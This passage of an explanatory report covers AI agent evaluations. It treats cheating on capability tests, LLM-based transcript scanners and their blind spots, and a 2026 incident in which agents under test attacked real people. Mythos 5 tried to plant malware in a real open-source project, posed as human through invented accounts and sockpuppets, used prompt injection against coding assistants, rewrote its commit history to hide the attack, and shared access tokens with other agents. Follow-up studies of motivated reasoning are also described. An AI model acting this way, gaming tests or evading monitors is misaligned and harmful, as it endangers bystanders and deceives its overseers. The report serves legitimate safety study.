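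In this example the highest score is only a third larger than the lowest. METR (2026) found a much worse case in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Like AISI, METR measures a time horizon, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

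METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The three figures are so far apart because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. Testers estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. If the agent appears to pass most of the long tasks, that length is beyond the range the test covers. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

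Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, including the one from its standard method. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so its own test contributed little. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

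### Reading thousands of transcripts

All these scoring rules depend on somebody finding the cheating, which takes a lot of reading. AISI's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. Spot checks take less time but easily miss something that happens in one run out of a hundred.

Evaluators therefore use language models to do much of the reading. AISI worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Users write scanners, small programs that each look for one thing, such as a refusal, a call to a missing tool, or a sign that the model has identified the task as a test. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends first reading some transcripts by hand to learn what to look for, then comparing a sample of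 the scanner's results with human judgements.

CAISI built its own system for the 2025 study and describes it in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models receive the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. Each model rates its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. Supplying the intended solution helped considerably, because without it the models had been flagging honest solutions as cheating, particularly in capture-the-flag tasks.

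CAISI deliberately set its early reviewer models to flag too many runs, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the model missed. Suppose agents cheat in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer model flags 90% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 9 real cases and about 50 honest runs. People then have about 59 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but they will miss one case, and they would greatly overstate the amount of cheating if they reported all 59 without checking them.

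AISI's monitor can also miss attempts to cheat. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified, but still treats its rates as lower bounds. If the monitor missed one attempt in five and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6% rather than 14.1%.

Very long runs are even harder to review. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a tool built on Inspect Scout that shows an agent's activities, its token use and the work of its sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) on one timeline, with links to the transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the tool on a single run, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper. The run produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents.

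A judge model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, choosing one research activity each time. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues say this shows only that the judge is consistent, since it could make the same mistake five times. The judge was also Opus 4.7, so it might share some of the agent's blind spots. To learn how often the labels are right, evaluators would need to compare them with labels from human experts.

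The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have rarely formed them, or the judge may have missed some because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour did not occur. A similar system could miss cheating if, for instance, an agent looked up an answer in an output that was mostly ordinary programming.

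The transcript can also have gaps. Transect labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, so the label would not show whether a sub-agent went beyond its instructions. A separate analysis of how the agents shared files missed some of their commands and direct messages, and it could not determine the purpose of 558 of the 922 file accesses it found.

Results also depend on the choice of judge. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which used Inspect Scout to check models' reasoning, compared three judge models. One was discarded because it often failed to answer in the required format, and Claude Opus 4.6 was chosen because it classified the reasoning best. Two institutes using different judges could therefore report different cheating rates for the same transcripts.

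Some critics think this repeats the original problem, because testers must now evaluate the evaluator. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a text is much easier than acting competently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a good reader even if it is a poor agent. This is convincing for kinds of cheating that testers can describe in advance, but less convincing for new kinds, which the judge's instructions and examples would not cover.

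Reading transcripts also turns up scores that are too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as a database error or a reference answer that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. But they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were less likely to notice faults that made a task too easy.

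### Something to remove, or something to report?

CAISI's study treats cheating mainly as a measurement problem. If an agent looks up an answer, its score no longer measures hacking skill, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the task may score lower than one that doesn't. CAISI has responded by moving its coding tests fully offline and limiting agents in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. According to Executive Gov, a draft NIST guide to benchmark testing also covers safeguards against cheating.

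CAISI also rewrote its instructions, which were part of the problem. It had never told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench flags online, or that they had to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. This is a good reason not to treat those cases as evidence of bad character in a model. CAISI considers a model's willingness to go against the spirit of instructions important, but separate from whether the score is valid.

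AISI puts more weight on that second question. A model that takes an unauthorised shortcut in a test might do the same in real use, where the result could be hard to check or the damage could be serious. For example, if a company asks an agent to test whether a safety measure works and the agent fakes a good result, the company may rely on a measure that doesn't work.

There is also a case for leaving the score alone, which Kirgis and colleagues discuss under the phrase "a win is a win". Real attackers don't follow rules, so an agent that finds an unexpected way in has arguably shown the ability that a government should worry about. They answer that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may disappear after a small change in the environment.

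Some kinds of cheating show more skill than others. A success that relies on an online write-up of the flag is almost no evidence of hacking ability, because no such write-up exists for a real company. Overloading a server would work on some real targets, but it takes little skill. But an agent that breaks out of its test machine may have done something harder than the task it was set. If testers simply mark that run as a failure, they lose evidence of a dangerous ability.

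It therefore makes sense to publish a score that counts cheating as failure, and to report separately how often agents tried to cheat, how they did it and what the rules were. The attempt rate needs as much care as the score. METR believes the wording of a task can change how often models cheat, and an impossible task leaves an agent no legitimate way to succeed. The extra checking also takes time, which is a problem for institutes that may have only a few days with a model before its release.

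Fixing the tests can make cheating harder to study. An agent without internet access can't look up the answer, so its score better reflects its skill, but testers don't find out whether it would have tried. A fall in detected cheating is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught them either to stop or to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary pre-release tests can distinguish these two possibilities, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

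## The July 2026 incident: agents under test act against real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing on two simulated networks also acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and disclosed them on 4 August in a public summary and a 35-page technical report. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and offer changes to) and invented people to vouch for the code. Most of the cheating AISI had seen in earlier tests threatened only the accuracy of a score, but this cheating involved outsiders who didn't know a test was taking place.

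### Why the agents had internet access

AISI was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new, harder one. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, both were versions of a network named "Doing Life". Each agent had to find flags inside the range, working from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had turned off the developers' classifiers, as it usually did in capability tests, and had left the agents connected to the open internet.

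AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, as a capable human attacker would. An attacker who meets an unfamiliar program looks up its known flaws and downloads software that exploits them. An agent with no connection has only the tools the testers installed, so it may fail because they left out the right one. Testers could install far more, but they would still have to guess what an agent might need, and the best agents are the most likely to find a route that nobody planned for.

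This is a good argument for letting agents download things, but a much weaker one for letting them open accounts, send messages or publish files, which no agent needed to do to solve the range. One website often allows all of these, however. GitHub, where most of the trouble happened, also hosts many security tools. A list of approved websites that included GitHub would have let many of July's actions through unless testers also blocked posting. Testers could avoid this by copying useful tools to their own server, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

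AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a list of approved sites for the cyber ranges had been in AISI's backlog since April because building harder ranges took priority. AISI was therefore working on measuring stronger agents before it had improved the controls on them.

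### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not find a way into its target, so it searched the internet for words from the range's fictional setting. One of them happened to appear in the name of a real developer's project on GitHub. The agent followed activity around that project to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the range's network records. Neither developer had any connection with AISI.

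These coincidences led the agent to assume that a machine inside the range would automatically install the project's next version, and it planned to take control of the machine by putting malicious code in that version. The assumption was wrong, and the attack could not have helped the agent solve its task.

The agent opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. The proposal contained a real bug fix and a hidden program that would download malware. The agent researched the backgrounds of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and worked out when one of them was likely to be online. It used three versions of the hidden code, replacing each after someone noticed it. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the earlier versions could have infected the project's developers and users. The last version relied on an address inside the range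 and would not have worked outside it.

The agent also sent the developers five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malicious files, and three contained messages urging the developers to accept the change. Gooding reports that AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers. The agent also hid instructions in a bug report where an AI coding assistant would see them but a person reading the page would not, a technique known as prompt injection. It left a fake automated notice for the next AI agent to read, claiming that the change already had approval.

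Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on an interview he gave to Reuters, identifies him as the bystander AISI had not named. Demir was suspicious of the code and ran it in a container, a closed-off space for running software. The agent was briefly able to run commands inside the container, where it looked for GitHub passwords and access keys but obtained none.

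Demir then warned the maintainer in public. The agent denied that its code was harmful, rewrote the record of its changes, and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the code. It timed the comments so that the two accounts would not look coordinated, then used the first account to thank the second for its verification. Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI agents, and that their replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He tested the code again, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and found he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request.

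### Agents that found each other's accounts

In a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories (project folders) on GitHub and put malicious code in them. The code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that keeps software components up to date. GitHub designed those containers to run untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that anything had escaped from them. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

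This agent had also published its account's access token, which works like a password. Agents in three other runs found and used the token. One of these agents was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The first agent left the others instructions in a shared repository on how to use the account.

AISI describes this as collaboration between independent agents, but accounts differ on how it began. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent leaked the token for other agents to find. The Hacker News and Gooding say instead that the agent's malicious program needed the token to receive commands through GitHub. If so, the sharing began as a side effect, and the cooperation came later, when the first agent chose to leave instructions instead of replacing the token.

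GPT-5.6 Sol then registered with six outside internet services and put a malicious server online to attack a machine in the range, but the server failed for a technical reason. Four Mythos 5 runs also made attack tools reachable from the public internet. These actions were outside the scope of the test but were aimed at the range. They are much less serious than deceiving a maintainer, though AISI counts each as one action in its total.

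### Three days undetected, then an hour to contain

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

That hour covers only AISI's response. The agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, about three days before anyone at AISI noticed. Detection also depended on the agent's use of Tor, which looked strange, as Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out, because the agents already had ordinary internet access. An agent that had used only the ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

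AISI suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, the same day. It also contacted GitHub, the maintainer, Demir and both AI companies. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with.

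AISI then searched all 122 runs, first with automated scans and then by hand. The runs contained 212,840 messages, about 1,745 each. By early August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR, and Anthropic said it would do its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Chaos Labs, a company that works on AI and financial risk, notes that this finding is narrow. The agents did affect the world outside the range, since they created real accounts and their code ran on other people's systems, but AISI found no evidence that this caused damage. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. GitHub's rules also helped, because the site doesn't run automatic checks on a newcomer's first contribution until a maintainer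 approves them.

The incident was one of several that became public within a few weeks. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared it with those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and concluded that the three had different causes and need different remedies.

| Whose test | How agents reached real systems | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited a flaw to leave a closed environment | Hugging Face, which they had attacked | Days |
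| Anthropic | A set-up mistake left the test connected to the internet | Anthropic, in a later review of 141,006 runs | Months, in the earliest case |
| AISI | AISI had allowed internet access | AISI's general security monitoring | Less than four days |

AISI compares well on speed of detection but badly on how its agents got online, since they could do so without finding a flaw or benefiting from a mistake.

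### Why the counts are not rates

AISI ran Mythos 5 on the challenge 43 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, and the other five models 44 times in total. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were all by Mythos 5. The intervals below use the Wilson formula, as for The Last Ones.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval | Actions |
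|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% | 0 |

In these figures, Mythos 5 went outside the test at about seven times the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent or done under the same conditions, so this ratio can't be taken at face value. With independent runs under the same conditions, two models equally likely to misbehave would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

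The runs were not independent, because agents in three of them used an account left behind in a fourth. If those three would otherwise have stayed within scope, the count would be seven of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and none of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents might have made their own accounts and gone outside the test anyway. It is impossible to tell from the counts, and the Wilson formula assumes that runs are independent.

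The models may not have faced the same test either. Some agents received the wrong instructions, as described below, and one range was harder than the other. If Mythos 5 had a larger share of the hard or faulty runs, its figure would be too high for a fair comparison. The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", and notes that AISI doesn't present the figures as a comparison and that its report doesn't establish that the models were tested under the same conditions.

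The number of actions is an even worse basis for a rate than the number of runs, because it depends on how AISI divides up a continuous effort. AISI says that the 19 actions arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. A reader of the technical report, commenting on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, counts seven actions in the most serious run. If AISI had treated those seven as one action, Mythos 5's total would be 11 instead of 17.

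The other five models never went outside the test, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that goes outside the test in one run out of five would still have about a 13% chance of not doing so in nine runs (0.8 to the ninth power). A weaker model might also get stuck too early to produce an elaborate plan, in which case its clean record would reflect a lack of skill.

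The counts show that this behaviour can happen without anyone asking for it, and that under these conditions it happened in more than one run. They can't be used to predict how often it will happen elsewhere, and AISI does not claim that they can.

### The wrong prompt and the other causes

AISI's public summary lists four contributing factors. Its technical report lists five, including the disabled classifiers, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

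A mistake in the prompt matters most for interpreting the test. AISI gave some agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. Those instructions put the intended entry point out of bounds, so an agent that believed them would conclude that no permitted solution existed. Gooding reports that this happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. It had seen an agent attack the test infrastructure in an earlier exercise that could not be solved.

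The wrong prompt doesn't fully explain the incident. AISI found that in some runs agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the incident may be more than a test artefact that correct instructions would fix. In the runs that had the wrong prompt, it gave the agent a reason to keep looking for another way in, but it doesn't explain why the agent turned to people and projects outside the range instead of stopping and reporting that the task seemed impossible.

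Measuring the effect of the mistake would require comparing otherwise similar runs with the right and wrong prompts. As an invented example, suppose agents went outside the test in six of 30 runs with the wrong prompt (20%) and four of 92 with the right one (about 4%). That would suggest that the mistake made the behaviour much more common but was not its only cause. Even real figures would need careful interpretation, because the mistake affected only the harder range and difficulty could account for part of the gap.

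AISI also lists persistence as a cause, and the testers had encouraged it. The reader who commented on Schneier's post quotes a line from AISI's instructions: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". This instruction is sensible when testing capabilities, because an agent that gives up early will look less capable than it is. But it also makes an agent that has run out of permitted approaches more likely to try ones that aren't permitted. AISI says it never told the agent to deceive anyone, and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

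The agents also had no explicit rule against what they did. The prompt said which networks were in and out of scope, but it did not say how agents could use the public internet or forbid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). AISI says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably without a rule for every case. The incident is evidence against that assumption, at least for Mythos 5 with its classifiers off.

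AISI was not monitoring the agents in real time and found the activity through general security checks. A second model that reviewed each action before it took effect could have stopped the pull request. AISI is now building such a monitor, but warns that monitoring is difficult in cyber tests because permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking. An action's destination may be easier to judge than its content. In this case, the range did not require the agent to post anything to a stranger's project on GitHub.

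The effect of disabling the classifiers is harder to assess. Anthropic said in October that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But a capability test has to run without those safeguards. Network controls and a monitor run by AISI would limit where the agent can act without hiding what it can do.

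AISI has since said that its staff must justify internet access rather than allow it by default. It will also check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it later rebuilt its test environment.

### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Anthropic said in a post on X that the test conditions were deliberately permissive and did not represent any of its production models, and that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment (reported in Meta.mk's *Нов инцидент на системите за вештачка интелигенција*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" (*AI agents went rogue again*).

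These statements are fair for the general public but less reassuring about Mythos 5's actual customers. Anthropic offers the model only to approved organisations for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that it ships without the classifiers used on Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart. If so, testing Mythos 5 with filters off was closer to its real use than Anthropic's statement suggests. The statements also offer no reassurance to bystanders like Demir, because testers will keep running models under unusual conditions, and an agent under test can reach the same people as any other agent.

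Several commentators thought that the way the test was set up had caused the agents' behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with that access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Chaos Labs argued that failures like this come mostly from how testers construct the evaluation, and that testers must enforce "out of scope" with a technical barrier rather than a line in a prompt that the model interprets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees this as an old problem, in which systems achieve their assigned goal in a way their designers did not want, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the behaviour.

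After reading AISI's prompt, Schneier similarly thought the models had not broken any rules but had found loopholes in them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. This explains the social engineering well, since no rule covered it, but it explains the cover-up less well, unless the agent thought everything was part of the exercise. In August, AISI couldn't establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic returned to that question in October.

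AISI accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and it has never claimed that an agent escaped. But it maintains that the agent's behaviour was new and went further than AISI had expected. It declined Scientific American's interview requests.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, gives the best reason for not blaming the faulty set-up alone. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, which have failed to prevent it despite having billions of dollars at stake. He takes this to suggest that the tendency is hard to train away. AISI's runs partly support him. All seven models could go online, but only two went outside the test, and even Mythos 5 stayed within it in 34 of 43 runs. The open connection made the behaviour possible, but differences between the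 models, the runs or both must explain why it occurred in only some runs.

Hobbhahn also called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and its disclosure the right decision, though he thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, thinks the summer's incidents were different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American.

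Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were a stunt to advertise how powerful their models were. That suspicion is harder to apply to AISI, which has no model to sell and whose report exposed its own mistakes. AISI does depend on public money and gains from attention to AI risk, so its word alone shouldn't settle the matter. But outsiders confirm important parts of its story. GitHub found breaches of its terms, and Demir had argued with the agent's accounts before he knew what they were.

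Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* notes that attackers have long tried to trick open-source maintainers into accepting bad code. Supply-chain security specialists now worry that agents could do it on a scale no human team could match. One agent spent a day and a half on a single project and failed. Hundreds of agents would find some projects where nobody was checking as Demir was, and Gooding points out that many maintainers are already overworked.

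### Who is liable for an agent under test

The incident raised the question of who is responsible when an agent that isn't on sale acts without anyone's direct instruction. Ordinary product law doesn't obviously cover this case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, names Anthropic and OpenAI as developers and AISI as a deployer. It lists open-source maintainers and GitHub users among those harmed, but records that nobody identified any real-world harm.

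The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal problem when an agent's activity violates a platform's terms of use. GitHub has confirmed that the agent's activity in AISI's test violated its terms. The firm also points to the false identities the agent used to influence real people, and to the harm malicious code could do to downstream users. It considers American laws against unauthorised computer access relevant mainly to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

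The agent's beliefs may matter less in court than to researchers. The firm thinks evidence that an agent recognised real targets could affect whether investigators judge the harm foreseeable and the supervision adequate, but it doesn't settle any legal test of intent. A tester that gives an agent hacking tools, an open connection and no live monitor would probably struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, particularly now that several incidents are public. In AISI's case, the lack of proven damage would presumably limit any claim for compensation. The firm writes from an American perspective, and different rules could apply to a claim against a British public body.

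Investigators normally rely on logs and project histories to establish what happened, but this agent edited its posts and rewrote the history of its code after Demir challenged it. AISI could reconstruct events because it had its own transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to keep logs that an agent cannot alter, and to tie every account and password to a known system and owner. Tying accounts to systems would also have helped here, because four runs had used the same GitHub account, and someone who saw only its public activity might not be able to tell which agent did what.

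Martin doubts that governments should legislate after each new incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability could deal with the immediate failures in testing. But he told Scientific American that people create agents and set their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that."

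## Model or test? The follow-up studies of the incident

Mythos 5's behaviour in July has two main explanations. One is that the model was disposed to overstep, and would do so in other difficult tasks too. The other is that the test produced the behaviour by giving the agent a very hard task, no explicit limits on using the internet, and surroundings that looked like an exercise. Studies that AISI and Anthropic published in September and October suggest that both contributed. Mythos 5 attacked much more often than other models in similar situations, but an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most runs.

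Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. If several models are tested in the same set-up and only one attacks, the difference comes from the model. If the same model stops attacking when it gets clearer instructions, the original instructions were part of the cause.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the developers were part of the exercise, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped it. If it continued despite such evidence, the mistaken belief can't fully explain the attack.

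### Replaying the attack with more information

UK AISI announced its findings on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), starts from the transcript of the most serious run.

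Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the agent's record to a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. This step, called compaction, is normal in long runs. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary, because these wrongly described real people and systems as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

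The researchers started the model from each edited summary and either let it continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. Another model made up the response to every command, so nothing reached the internet. For each model, they ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225. They counted a continuation as an attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

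Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications did not make it attack less often. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 continuations, which suggests a true rate of at least 87% (the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval).

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 continuations (12%, with an interval from 4% to 30%). The same model with the same facts had attacked every time without that section, so the missing prohibition mattered a great deal. The three remaining attacks are still worrying, although the order came in an unusual form. Rules about scope normally appear in the agent's instructions, but this one was in the summary and contradicted the rest of it, which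 described an attack in progress.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

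The other models also started from an attack that Mythos 5 had planned and begun. GPT-5.5 often continued it, but never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's larger set of simulated scenarios, where it had to devise an attack on its own. The two experiments used different measures, but the contrast suggests that an agent is more likely to carry on with an attack when its notes contain a half-finished one.

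### A warning works better before the attack begins

Anthropic published its own replays on the same day in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari. This is good evidence that the model mattered, because every model started from the same position with the same information.

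Anthropic also changed the moment at which Mythos 5 received a warning. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the attack, original notes | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack, notes warned of harm to real people | Started it in 13% |
| During the attack, no new evidence | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
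| During the attack, explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

The first two rows seem to conflict with AISI's finding that clarifications made no difference, probably because AISI's replays started later, when the malicious code was ready to submit. That makes them closer to the last two rows. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes led it to treat its route as valid, and it then discounted signs that it was causing harm.

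If this is right, testers can do more by stating the limits at the start than by correcting the agent later. A single measured rate can also mislead, because the same model may look cautious or reckless depending on when testers give the same warning.

### Did the agent think its targets were real?

In August, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. For the October study, it had the full written reasoning of every model it analysed, which it had lacked for some models in its earlier work on cheating. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons were frequently bad.

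For example, the maintainer's project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but many human programmers use the assistant and keep such a file. The model also inferred that the maintainer was working from inside the range because machines there had looked up the addresses of GitHub and other common services. Those lookups had no particular connection with the maintainer.

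Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind and counted how often models used each one when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistakes. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In another experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. It answered "simulated" more often as the attack went on, although the evidence did not support this.

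They conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish its task over those the evidence supported. Consistent with this, Infobae reports that Mythos 5, in its reasoning, treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real.

That all the bad arguments pointed the same way is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so a model that reached the right answer had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A stronger test would reverse the incentive, for example with a task that the agent could finish only if it treated a simulated person as real. If the bad arguments then favored the person being real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

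In many runs, the agent may not have formed any view about whether its targets were real. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. For the rest, carelessness is a simpler explanation than a biased belief.

### GPT-6 Astra in 100 simulated tests

The replays concern one attack on one project. AISI built 100 simulated hacking tests to find out whether such attacks are more common. On 28 September it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two older models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scenarios worked.

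Each scenario gave the agent a hacking challenge and named the parts of a network that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The summary included some suggested next steps, but none involved attacking outside software. OpenAI's classifiers were off. As in the replays, other language models imitated the tools and websites, using Petri, an open-source program for testing how models behave.

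In a typical attack, Astra found that the target used a component whose name matched or resembled that of a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer and wrote malicious code. Then it opened an account under a false identity and submitted the code to the maintainer, sometimes after sending a few harmless contributions to gain trust.

Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Astra reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver the malicious code, in 29% of runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. Many runs ended because the agent could not get past an imitation CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated users) or obtain an email address, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

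In October, Järviniemi and colleagues extended the test to eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
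| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
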